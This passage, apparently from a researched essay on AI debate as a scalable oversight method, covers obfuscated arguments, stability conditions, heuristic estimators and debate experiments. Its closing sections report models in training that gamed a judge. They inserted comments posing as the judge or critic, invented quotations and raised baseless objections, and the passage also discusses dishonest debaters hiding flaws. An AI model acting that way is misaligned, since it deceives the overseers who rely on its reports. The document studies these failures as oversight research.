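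The number of checks then depends only on how rare the problem must be. For the contract, about 300 random checks were enough for 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the combinations contain a loophole. Making the limit ten times smaller takes ten times as many checks, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 and a limit of one in a million about 3 million.

The judge also has to draw the cases from the situations that matter. Suppose that 1% of all possible customer requests make a system give out private data. If customers make those requests half the time, half of all requests will leak data. An attacker is worse, because he can look for a bad request and then use it every time.

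In some settings a single bad case can do serious damage. If testers run an AI system on a million random requests and it never does anything dangerous, they can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous behavior is below about three in a million. A system that handles 100 million requests a day could still give up to about 300 dangerous responses every day.

Random testing would almost certainly miss the hidden string. The program returns 1 on at most 1% of inputs, and even on at most one in a billion. But if it decides whether to approve bank transfers, and its author knows the string, neither bound shows that the money is safe. A claim that an AI system is safe may have the same weakness if the system misbehaves only on requests that contain a particular trigger.

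*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* deals with this partly by restricting its claim to low-stakes uses. Its argument also relies on online training, in which developers keep training the system while people use it. This can correct an error after it happens, which is good enough for a poor answer to a routine question but too late if the error is irreversible.

Developers can sometimes change the system so that a universal claim becomes easy to prove. If the bank's program can only recommend transfers, and a person has to approve each one, then "no input makes the program move money" follows from its permissions. Somebody still has to check that the permissions work, but that is a much smaller task than searching 10³⁰ strings. The proof doesn't cover whether the recommendations are good, and an employee who approves them without reading them would bring back the original problem.

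## What happens when the honest side knows the answer but cannot argue for it?

People often know things they can't justify. A doctor may recognize an illness at a glance and struggle to explain how. AI systems probably have a lot of knowledge like this, because they learn from examples rather than arguments. Whether debate can bring it out depends on whether the debater also knows the answers to the smaller questions that the main question splits into.

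### Intuition about every position in Go

"AI Safety via Debate", a 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, uses the board game Go as an example. DeepMind's AlphaZero program can choose an excellent move, but only a player of similar strength could tell that it is excellent. A second copy of the program can reply with its best countermove, and the two copies can continue until the game ends. Even a novice can judge this debate by checking that the moves are legal and counting the score.

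In a debate about Go, neither debater explains its evaluations. Suppose Alice claims that Black can win from a certain position. If it is Black's turn, at least one legal move must lead to a position Black can win. If it is White's turn, every legal move must do so. The rules of Go determine how the claim breaks into smaller claims about the next positions, so Alice doesn't have to invent this decomposition and the judge doesn't have to assess it. If Alice can evaluate any position correctly, she can answer every smaller claim, so the decomposition is solvable.

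But it isn't stable. At Black's turns ρ is 1, because Alice only has to name one winning move, while at White's turns ρ equals the number of legal replies, because a single good reply would refute her. In an endgame where White has three turns left and five legal replies at each, the product of ρ over those turns is 125, and Li and colleagues' protocol would need about 370 debates to catch a false claim with 95% probability. For a whole game with 200 replies at each of 100 turns, the product is about 10²³⁰.

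Go fails the stability condition badly, yet self-play has produced the strongest Go players. Self-play works because White chooses his own replies. If Alice's claim is false and Bob evaluates positions as well as she does, he can see which reply refutes her, and one game is enough. The protocol of Li and colleagues doesn't use this skill, because Bob picks a part at random. In prover-estimator debate, a dishonest Bob can spread his error over the 200 replies in amounts so small that an honest Alice can't gain enough from any one of them.

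Real Go programs also make mistakes. If White has to find the one refuting reply at each of 20 turns and has a 95% chance each time, his chance of finding all 20 is only 36%. Alice may also make a mistake after he does, so one game between strong players is good evidence about a position but not proof.

The judge could use the 2018 rules for questions like Go and a stable protocol for everything else, if he knew which questions were like Go. But he can't learn this from the debate itself. When Alice defends a false claim by listing intervals that supposedly contain no factor, the debate looks like a game that Bob has lost, even though Bob had no way to tell which interval contained one. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes says researchers would need a protocol that identifies debates that follow the debaters' own understanding, so that they could easily tell which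 part contains a flaw. The judge could then trust some arguments that are both long and unstable.

### Translation without paired texts

Barnes mentions an example from Christiano that is much harder for debate than Go. Suppose a model has read huge amounts of English and of another language, with no dictionary, translated texts or bilingual speaker to correct it. It may still learn to translate, because words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts in both languages.

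Alice translates a sentence as "The harvest failed, so the village moved." Bob, a copy of the same model, says the sentence means "The harvest was good, so the village stayed." Both copies know Alice is right, but the judge reads only English.

Alice can claim that a word means "failed". The judge can't check this, so Alice says that the word mostly appears in passages about drought and debt. The judge can't read those passages either, and if she translates them, he has no more reason to believe the new translations than the old one. Eventually she can reach questions that anyone could answer, such as how often two words occur in the same sentence. But the judge has no rule for turning such counts into the meaning of a sentence, and Alice doesn't remember the counts.

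Barnes described this memory problem in a 2021 interview with Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP. A model may rely on a heuristic only because it worked throughout training. To defend it in a debate, the model would have to say how well the heuristic did on each half of the training data, so that its opponent could challenge one of the two figures. Repeating this split thirty times would narrow a billion examples to one, which the judge could look up. But an efficient model would keep the heuristic without storing the scores needed for this argument.

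Debate can favor a lie over the truth if Alice has to guess the scores. Suppose both debaters know that the heuristic was right on 91% of the billion examples, but not which ones it got wrong. They debate the total in the same way as the number of primes, except that Bob has to pick each half at random. An honest Alice claims 910 million successes, so she has to call about 9% of the single examples failures. Because she guesses which ones, the judge finds her wrong and she loses about 16% of the time (0.91 × 0.09 for missed failures, plus the same for false ones). If she claims a perfect record instead, she calls every example a success and loses only 9% of the time.

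The judge wouldn't need this debate for a heuristic that applies to most of the data, because he could measure its success rate on 1,000 random examples. Random sampling doesn't help if the heuristic is about something rare, such as a word that appears in 40 sentences out of a billion, since the sample will almost certainly not include it.

### Questions of mathematical taste

Jacob Pfau, another commenter on the 2025 post, proposed a way to study such questions. The debaters, but not the judge, see a textbook's proof of theorem X, and the debaters argue over whether that proof uses theorem Y.

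Suppose Alice and Bob are debating which proof of the fundamental theorem of algebra a book uses. The theorem says that every non-constant polynomial has a root among the complex numbers. The book proves it with Liouville's theorem, which says that a bounded function that is differentiable on the whole complex plane must be constant. Alice says so, but Bob denies it and presents a different proof, which counts how many times a curve winds around a point. The judge can check both proofs line by line, but both are correct, so checking them doesn't show which one the book uses.

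Alice knows the answer because she has seen the page, but she can't show it to the judge. She can only argue that her proof is more natural or clearer for this kind of book. Pfau thinks it is unclear what independent evidence would look like here. He sees these questions as stand-ins for research advice, such as which experiment to run next, where experts often rely on similar judgments. One advantage over translation is that researchers can open the book and measure how often the judge was right.

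### Why the completeness theorems don't apply

Write L(u) for the correct answer to a question u and A(u) for Alice's answer. To be sure of winning with a true answer to the question x, Alice needs a tree of parts that the judge accepts as valid, with A(u) = L(u) for every part u in the tree. In the translation example she has A(x) = L(x), but

for every acceptable tree that she can find, there is a part u with A(u) ≠ L(u).

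The completeness theorems assume that the honest debater can argue for the true answer. When she can't, they don't guarantee that she wins. The soundness theorems still hold, so false answers lose, but true answers can now lose too.

Suppose the judge would accept a translation if a majority of 99 tests favored it, and 60 of them do. In Li and colleagues' protocol with a limit of 4 on ρ, Alice must claim that at least 66 tests favor her. She doesn't know which ones do, so she picks 66 at random, and Bob picks one of those for the judge to check. That test favors her only 61% of the time, and her chance of winning ten debates in a row is 0.7%. Because the judge expects an honest Alice never to lose, the judge almost always rejects the correct translation.

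He could count her wins instead. If only 40 tests favored a translation, Alice would win about 40% of the time, and with enough debates he could tell 40% from 61%. But he could get the same result by drawing tests at random himself, so Alice's knowledge of the language would add nothing.

Alice can sometimes infer the answers to the parts from the answer to the whole. For example, if she knows that a number is prime, she knows that none of her intervals contains a factor. But such a split is never stable. If the answer to the whole determines the answer to every part, then changing any one part's answer would change the answer to the whole, so ρ equals the number of parts. For a stable split, Alice has to know something about the parts that she can't infer from the answer to the whole.

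Stability would be easy to achieve if Alice didn't have to answer the parts, as Irving pointed out in the comments on the 2025 post. She could turn any fragile list of steps into a polynomial, as in the proof of IP = PSPACE, and have abundant evidence. But she would have to know the polynomial's values, which in general depend on the answers to all the steps.

In prover-estimator debate, the honest side loses in another way. Suppose ρ is 2 and there are three splits, so that Alice earns 1/16 if the draw from Bob's opening probability matches her answer. Bob says her translation is certainly wrong. An honest Alice is supposed to make up for this by picking the part where his estimate is furthest from the truth, but she can't tell which part. If she finds no estimate she can beat, she earns nothing for the right answer and 1/16 for the wrong one. Bob knows the translation is right too, but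 he does better by denying it.

### When a theorem stands behind the intuition

A debater can learn from a primality test that a 600-digit number is composite without finding a factor. She may sound like the translator when she can't name one, but she can prove that the test works.

The proof for Fermat's test is short. Take the prime 7, multiply each number from 1 to 6 by 2, and divide by 7. The remainders are 2, 4, 6, 1, 3 and 5, which are the same six numbers in a different order. So 1 × 2 × … × 6 and 2⁶ × (1 × 2 × … × 6) leave the same remainder when divided by 7. Since 7 is prime and doesn't divide 1 × 2 × … × 6, that product cancels, and 2⁶ leaves a remainder of 1. The same argument works for every prime except 2, so an odd number that fails the test can't be prime. Alice can write out the proof along with the transcript of her calculation.

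A dishonest opponent can still say that the proof contains a mistake he can't find, but this is a weak excuse when the proof is short. In her 2025 comments, Barnes points out that the debaters can use mathematical concepts to quickly check whether a proposed step is correct. They have nothing similar for checking the claim that an interval contains no factor.

The judge may not need to share these concepts. Irving and colleagues describe a judge who knows no category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters agree that one object is the "left adjoint" of a second object, that the second object is unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The judge can then see that the first object is unique without knowing what a left adjoint is. This works because mathematicians use the term according to fixed rules. The words Alice needs for the textbook question, "natural" and "clear",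 have no such rules, and Irving and colleagues worry that much of human reasoning relies on words like these.

Knowledge can also become easier to defend over time. A model that had only seen lists of primes and composites might discover the pattern behind Fermat's test without a proof. Like the translator, it would have only a heuristic that had worked on all its training data, until somebody proved the theorem. Proofs may make it possible to argue for some of what AI systems now know by intuition, although a theorem is unlikely to settle which proof a textbook author preferred.

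### Whether it is safe to reject a true answer

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol "errs on the side of safety" by rejecting an answer when the prover can't find a stable argument for it. Irving and colleagues took a similar view in 2018, writing that it is fine for the judge to end up honestly ignorant but that "successful lies could be disastrous". *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of debates between people, does not claim that debate draws out everything the debaters know. It expresses the hope that when debate fails to do so, the judge will be left uncertain rather than confident in the wrong answer.

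Rejecting true answers also matters less if it rarely happens. Barnes thinks it is easy to give examples, such as translation, of knowledge that has no compact and stable argument, but says that "maybe these are relatively rare". She adds that the honest debaters in her own experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more robust arguments from independent evidence. In 2020, she and Christiano were less hopeful. They thought experts have good reason to be 90% confident in far more answers than they could justify to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. Neither view is based on measurement, and Brown-Cohen and Irving's post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments.

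Pfau asked Barnes why the prover-estimator result shouldn't change people's minds about obfuscated arguments. He suggested that she might have already realized that they threaten only completeness, in which case the result should still be news to most people who knew of the problem. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem and didn't think the new protocol solved her 2020 examples.

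Irving had already agreed with Barnes's first comment, which made the same general point, so there is little disagreement about the facts. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected it to change. The July 2026 version keeps the title, but its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

Whether losing true answers is harmless depends on what happens when a claim is rejected. In the 2021 interview, Barnes imagines a model that proposes a plan and a second copy that objects that the model proposed it because it would give the model a lot of power. The judge rejects the plan if the critic can back this up, and approves it if the critic can't and the plan otherwise looks good.

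If the critic is right but knows it only by intuition, the judge rejects a true objection and a dangerous plan goes ahead. This failure of completeness causes the same harm as a failure of soundness. The developers could avoid it by requiring the first model to prove that its plan is safe, but they would then reject every good plan whose safety the model knows only by intuition.

Rejecting a claim is therefore safe only if it is the one that would have led somebody to act. Barnes wanted more from an alignment method because people who could learn everything a model knows could ask it whether it was deceiving them. She thought this ability would be enough to catch deception, but was less sure that it was necessary.

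### What training teaches a debater who can't explain

Training on debates also changes which answers a model gives. Suppose Alice recommends experiments, and her intuition sometimes disagrees with the best argument she can write down. In those cases, suppose her intuitive choice is right 75% of the time and the choice she can defend is right 20% of the time. If the judge runs enough debates to catch false answers, the choice she can defend wins 20% of the time. The intuitive choice almost never wins, because she can't defend it even when it is right. She learns to recommend the choice she can defend, although her intuitive choice is almost four times as likely to be correct.

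The protocol has worked as designed here, since no false answer earned a reward. The developers could even be pleased, because the remaining answers are all correct and well argued. They would notice the loss only by comparing Alice's recommendations with those she would have made before training.

On a yes-or-no question, the effect may be weaker. If Alice can defend neither "yes" nor "no", both answers lose about equally often, so the reward doesn't favor either, and she may keep the answer she would have given before. Pfau expects that what language models learn in areas where people can check answers will carry over to looser questions. He thinks the practical value of debate depends on the resources needed to make this carry-over more reliable. If he is right, debate could improve a model's answers even on questions it can't debate, but none of the theorems cover this effect.

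Irving and colleagues expected that some questions would be too hard to settle, and suggested that the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that ignorance is justified. This would protect the judge from a false translation. Alice could say that debate cannot settle the sentence's meaning, and Bob could not show otherwise. But the judge would be rewarding a model that withholds a translation it knows. Developers would notice if a model pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, though they might be unable to tell whether a particular plea was right.

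They also worried that winning a debate might take more capacity than knowing the answer. Systems trained by debate would then be weaker than other systems, and people would have less reason to use them. Part of their reply was that people may not want answers that nobody can explain, even from a stronger system, because such a system would be harder to trust. In their view, waiting for a system that can explain itself would still bring most of the benefit, if the delay is acceptable.

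Barnes suggested in 2021 that training might also reduce the problem, because debate rewards models for reasoning in ways they can explain. She speculated that people discard the reasons behind their judgments partly because keeping them has never been very useful. If models won more debates when they could recall the reasons for their answers, training might teach them to keep those reasons. This would help most where the model once had explicit reasons, such as a proof it worked through. It would help less with translation, where the evidence for an answer is spread thinly over millions of sentences.

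## Can other evidence stand in for the missing argument?

Suppose Alice can't explain her answer, but she has answered many similar questions before and people later found out which of her answers were right. She can instead defend the claim that she is usually right on questions like this one, so the judge doesn't need to follow her reasoning.

### A track record

If Alice was right on 380 of 400 questions, her success rate is 95%. The usual margin of error is

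1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2 points either way. Cutting it to 1 point would take about 1,800 questions.

The judge may not have time to look up all 400 results, but the debaters can argue about them as they would about published papers. Suppose Alice says that 380 answers were right and claims a success rate of at least 90%. Her claim is false only if at least 21 of the 380 were wrong, so ρ is 380/21, or about 18. If she claims the full 95%, one wrong entry would refute her and ρ is 380, so she does better to claim a little less than her record shows.

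A record on 400 questions is useful evidence only if those questions resemble the one at issue. Suppose biopsies have settled 400 of Alice's skin diagnoses, and she was right about 356 of 360 adults but only 24 of 40 children. If the new patient is a child, the relevant accuracy is 60%, with a margin of error of 15 points because there were only 40 cases.

Bob can help here by pointing out that the patient is a child. But a dishonest Bob could search the 20 mistakes for anything they have in common, such as happening on a Tuesday, and then object that today is also a Tuesday. The judge can guard against this by accepting only groups that the debaters named before they saw the results, or by testing Alice on new cases from the group.

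A track record is impossible when nobody can ever check an answer, as with a language that has no bilingual speakers. The textbook question from the last section is easier because researchers can open other textbooks and score Alice's guesses about them.

A less obvious problem is that people can answer most of the questions they can check. A model that reports what it knows and a model that reports what people would say could both score 95% on those questions. They would differ only on questions that people can't check, where the judge most needs to know which model he has, so more test questions of the same kind won't help.

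A track record could also support the claim that Bob would have found any flaw in Alice's argument. Barnes and Christiano note that an honest Alice could defeat a vague suspicion if she convinced the judge of this, but she may be unable to because her confidence rests on "an intuition based on seeing many examples". Researchers could collect those examples by planting flaws in sound arguments and counting how many Bob finds. The more he finds, the more his failure to find a flaw in Alice's argument counts in her favor.

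However, a dishonest Alice hides her flaws on purpose, so planted flaws must be just as hard to find. A Bob who finds every arithmetic slip would still fail to find the interval that contains a large prime factor.

### Several independent lines of evidence

Alice may have no single convincing argument but several weak ones. Suppose her answer starts at even odds of being right, and each piece of evidence is four times as likely to turn up if it is right as if it is wrong. One piece raises the probability that she is right to 80%. Three independent pieces raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. Barnes suspects that the honest debaters in her experiments could have used this tactic more.

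Like majority votes on each step, several long lines of evidence protect an honest Alice from slips but don't expose a dishonest one. If a dishonest Alice offers three 100-step proofs of a false claim, each may contain a single hidden mistake, and Bob still has only a 1 in 100 chance of finding the mistake in a given proof.

Many short lines of evidence are much better than one long proof. Suppose there are 20 lines, each resting on five checks that must all come out right, and the judge accepts the claim if at least 11 lines support it. Alice says that 16 do, so 6 of those would have to fail for the judge to reject the claim. ρ is therefore 16/6 for the choice of a line and 5 for the choice of a check, and the product is about 13. A 100-step proof has the same number of checks, but its ρ is 100.

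The judge also needs to know how Alice chose her 20 lines. Suppose each line has a 20% chance of supporting a false answer. If the lines are independent and the judge fixed the 20 before anyone looked at them, the chance that 11 or more would support the false answer is less than one in a thousand. But if Alice can search through 1,000 possible lines, she will find about 200 that support it and can present the best 16 without saying anything false about them. So either Bob must be able to add his own lines, or the judge must fix the list in advance.

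Independence is harder to establish. If Bob notices that six of the studies used the same survey, he can point this out and the judge can check. But if all of Alice's evidence comes from her own intuition, as with her translations, the judge may have nothing to check, and one consistent mistake could make all the evidence seem to agree. The method works for knowledge supported by several pieces of evidence that other people can examine.

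### Writing down what the data taught

Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by reasoning in steps from knowledge gained by finding patterns in data. Debate suits the first kind. For the second, they point to learning the prior, or imitative generalization. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. This approach looks for a written set of background assumptions that people consider plausible and can use to predict the data correctly.

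Suppose a hospital has a million lung scans with known diagnoses, more than any doctor could study, and wants to diagnose new scans from other hospitals. The procedure is:

1. Propose a note, Z, that describes how to read a scan. It can contain rules, estimates and explanations.
2. Ask people how plausible Z is, before they look at any of the data.
3. Show people one scan at a time and ask how likely each diagnosis would be if Z were true.
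4. Train models to imitate both kinds of judgment, so that a computer can score any note on all million scans.
5. Search for the note with the highest total score,

log P(Z) + Σ log P(diagnosis | scan, Z),

where P(Z) is the plausibility from step 2 and the sum runs over all the scans.

6. Give the winning note to people, have them diagnose a random sample of the new scans with its help, and train a model to imitate them on the rest.

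People judge one scan at a time, and in step 6 the model only has to handle scans like those in its sample. The people deal with the change from the old scans to the new ones.

This might help if, for example, most of the sick patients were scanned on a machine that prints a small mark in the corner of the image. One note might list a cloudy patch in the lower lung as the sign of disease, while another lists the mark. Both may fit the old data equally well, and a neural network trained directly on the scans might pick up either rule. People find the note about the mark absurd, so they choose the other one.

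Asking a model to explain its predictions is weaker, because the explanation could sound good but be unrelated to how the model works. Here, a person relying on the note has to make correct predictions.

But enough data can outweigh people's sense of what is plausible. Suppose people consider the patch note 10,000 times more plausible than the mark note, but the mark note gives the correct diagnosis an average probability of 91% instead of 90%. After 1,000 scans, the data favor the mark note by a factor of about (0.91/0.90)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63,000, which outweighs people's judgment that it is absurd. The method therefore works only if people are extremely skeptical of bad assumptions, or if the bad assumptions don't predict the data better than the good ones.

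People may also be poor judges of plausibility. A useful note could contain thousands of unfamiliar claims that depend on one another, and nobody knows how to assign a probability to all of them together. Supporters of the approach reply that no better standard is available than the judgment of people helped by AI systems. That is a reasonable argument for using this judgment as the prior, but it doesn't show that the prior is good enough.

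The search also takes a lot of work, since scoring 10,000 candidate notes on a million scans requires 10 billion judgments. Models make nearly all of them, but people have to keep supplying new examples as the search moves on to new kinds of notes. Searching through long texts is probably harder than training a network on the scans, and a developer who finds it much harder will be tempted to skip it.

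The note itself may be the biggest obstacle. Writing out what a large model has learned could take trillions of words, so the proposal is to have another network produce any passage on request. Two models could then debate a diagnosis, assuming the note is true, and show the judge only the relevant passages. Another option is to make the note a neural network with labels on its parts, such as "this part detects cloudy patches". The labels would have to be right, but the network would fit the old scans just as well if the part that detects the mark were wrongly labeled "cloudy patches".

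If all this worked, it would help with the heuristics from the last section, whose record Alice couldn't remember well enough to defend. The search for a learned note goes through the data in advance, and later debates can cite the result.

Learning the prior remains a research proposal, and it covers only knowledge that people can put into a usable form. A comment under *notes on learning the prior* mentions the option of letting a model act only on knowledge that people can interpret. That would be safer, but the model would have to ignore whatever it knows only by intuition.

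### Estimates that can be revised

Sometimes Alice can't prove a claim but can show that its failure would be a strange coincidence. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to make this reasoning exact. They start from an informal rule that mathematicians already use. When they know nothing about how two events are related, mathematicians estimate the chance that both happen by multiplying their probabilities, and they revise the estimate if somebody points out a connection.

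They illustrate it with twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13. How many are there below a million? A number of about the size of x is prime with probability roughly 1/ln x, so the first guess for x and x + 2 both being prime is 1/(ln x)². Adding this up over all the numbers to a million gives about 6,250 pairs. Then come the revisions:

- If x is odd, so is x + 2. This doubles the estimate to about 12,500.
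- Neither number may be divisible by 3. If the two events were independent, this would happen 4/9 of the time, but it really happens 1/3 of the time, because x has to leave a remainder of 2. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4, to about 9,400.
- Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all the larger primes bring it down to about 8,250.

The true number is 8,169. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but the estimate suggests very strongly that there are.

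The same first guess again gives about 6,250 pairs for x and x + 1, but the only pair of primes is 2 and 3, because one of two consecutive numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues also estimate whether a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It has none, but their first answer is that it almost certainly has one. The estimate falls to zero once somebody notices that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. So an estimate of 100% here means only that nobody has yet pointed out a reason to doubt it.

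Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They call this program a heuristic estimator and list six properties it should have, such as accepting ordinary proofs, ignoring irrelevant arguments, and giving the same answer if someone repeats an argument. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that had all six.

Such a program would suit debate well, because Alice and Bob could both submit arguments for it to combine. But valid arguments can still mislead. Suppose the question is the sum of 100 numbers, each of which is +1 or −1 and hard to compute. With no arguments, the estimate is 0. Alice proves that 30 of the numbers are +1, and the estimate rises to 30. If the other 70 are all −1, the true sum is −40. Bob can correct the estimate only if he can find proofs about the others, so his limited computing power matters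 here too.

An estimate can also fail because somebody arranged a coincidence. The program described earlier computes a hash of a 100-digit binary string and compares it with a stored value. If the hash has 256 binary digits, the presumption of independence gives a chance of about 2¹⁰⁰/2²⁵⁶, practically zero, that some string matches. But if the program's author chose a string and stored its hash, a match certainly exists. A correct estimate has to account for where the stored value came from.

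Since 2025, most of the progress has been on neural networks. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did their work, turned to the more concrete goal of estimating what a network does more accurately than by running it on random inputs. ARC says it plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

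*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this for a simple kind of network with random weights. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how averages and correlations change from layer to layer. It tracks more complicated relationships only up to a chosen limit. In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling at the most detailed setting.

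The advantage was larger for rare events. Sampling 5,695 inputs reveals almost nothing about an event that happens once in 570,000 runs, but Wu and colleagues estimated such probabilities to within 30% with about the same amount of computation. Though random checks can't support a claim that something almost never happens, an honest Alice could defend one with a method like this.

However, the guarantees cover only networks with random weights. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, the method worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly because the weights were no longer random. They expect that an estimator for trained networks would need information about how training produced the weights, much as in the hash example. They leave this case open, along with networks designed to mislead the estimator.

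ARC has since opened the problem to outsiders through a contest. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the round that began in June 2026 uses random networks four times as deep as those in the warm-up, and the prizes total more than $150,000. The field is still small, with an estimated one to ten people working on it full time, according to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*.

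Better estimators would still need a formal definition of what they are estimating. "The program returns 1" and "this network's output is above 3" both have one. "The translation is correct" doesn't, unless somebody can supply a function that scores translations, and a judge who had that function wouldn't need Alice's argument.

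## Do the arguments that people and models make meet these conditions?

An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can answer every part of her argument and her conclusion would still hold despite small errors in those parts. The closest thing to a test of whether ordinary arguments meet these conditions is a series of debates between people that Barnes and Christiano ran before they wrote up the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

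The debaters, some of them paid contractors, knew a lot of physics. They argued about physics problems in front of judges recruited online who knew little physics. The first judges were often inattentive or reasoned badly, so the researchers began to screen them. Judges had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly, but they also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated problems would still be too hard for them.

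One problem was about what happens to the water level when icebergs with different things inside them melt. Others involved a circular train track and a ball attached to a pole by a string. In the early debates, dishonest debaters used tricks that better rules could stop. For example, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air bubble inside it in one place, and the ice alone in another, which changed how much of the iceberg was underwater. Cross-examination would expose this, but it requires questioning a saved copy of the debater, and people can't be copied. Instead, the researchers had a teammate read the debate only up to the ambiguous statement and then answer questions about it.

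Obfuscated arguments remained a problem after all these changes. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying. Each argument was a tree of sub-questions, and at the early splits it was unclear which half contained the mistake. A reader of their post noticed that in the debate about the ball, the honest debater had doubted every part equally, as would someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

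The honest arguments looked fragile too. Barnes and Christiano published two partial trees of about 30 statements each, both less than half filled in. The debaters hardly disagreed about the final statements. Their largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favor the honest side. Suppose 30 final statements must all be true and each is 99% likely. If the errors are independent, at least one statement is false 26% of the time, and ρ is 30. In another honest argument, about a problem with three icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had looked at one particular statement, because too little thought had gone into which Wikipedia passages could support it.

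This evidence concerns debaters with limited computing power, as the theorems do, but it is informal. Barnes and Christiano don't report how many debates they ran or how often the honest side won. In her interview with Filan, Barnes said that they had "eyeballed" the arguments and hadn't robustly shown by experiment that a dishonest debater can do this. They also hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. In debates without a fixed structure, the benefit of obfuscation was less clear, because a dishonest debater already had plenty of easier tricks. The debates show that skilled people can write arguments about mechanics whose flaws are hard to find, but not how common such arguments are or whether an honest debater who tried harder could have found a more stable argument.

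### Experiments without training

Most debate experiments with language models test whether a judge gives more accurate verdicts after a debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues summarize the early results, many of them on questions about long passages, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debates helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between models helped a judge who couldn't see the passage. A study Kenton led before the 2026 paper had mixed results when the judge could see everything the debaters could see.

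The theorems already explain why hiding the passage from the judge makes debate easier. A debater who says that the passage contains a sentence can quote it, so the claim has a short certificate. These experiments show that models can use such quotations, but are weak evidence about arguments that no single quotation can settle.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this advantage by showing the judge the whole task. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was a judge that heard only from the model that wrote the solution. The table shows the change in the judge's score, which is the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge that approves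 everything does badly.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in the judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | +15.7 |

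(With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.) In the three pairs where debate helped, it cut the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge did much less checking once a critic was involved. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's objections. They acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A later version, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

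Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in the May experiments. Nearly all of the effect came from the critic's first objection, which often gave an input on which the program failed. The claim that a program is wrong is the easiest kind for a debate to settle, because one example proves it. Nobody split a claim into parts, so the results are evidence about judge accuracy but not about whether an honest debater with limited computing power can defend a long argument.

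### Training with debate

Debate can also supply the reward in training, as the 2018 proposal intended. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training models to debate. They used questions with two possible answers and assigned the debaters their sides, so a debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This setup measures skill at debating, but not whether training leads a model to choose the true answer.

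Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this second question. Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob criticizes her solution, and a weaker model, kept fixed during training, judges. The judge gives eight verdicts on each solution. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favor, and Bob's is the remaining share. The same model plays Alice and Bob, so the debaters have equal abilities.

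When the judge rewarded Alice without a debate, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, although her reward kept rising. She had learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. By 60% of the way through training, almost all her answers did this. When Bob criticized her answers, her accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the 72.6% peak without debate.

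This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited Bob to 150 words. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Even with the limit, he used bold type and capital letters, and when the judge was weaker he invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues also mention another project from 2026 in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with baseless objections.

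If Bob can defeat a correct solution, the debate violates completeness. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this to some extent in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as he can whether or not his client is guilty. After training, they discard Bob and keep only Alice's first answer. Doubly-efficient debate would still need Bob to check the finished system's answers, and this Bob would be useless for that because he rarely conceded by the end of training.

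The theorems' two conditions don't apply to this experiment, because the judge reads Alice's entire solution and nobody splits it into parts. The judge also rules on whether the final answer is right, not on whether each step is. Even if Bob shows that one step is wrong, the judge may still have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer is correct anyway, which the judge never has to do in the theorems.

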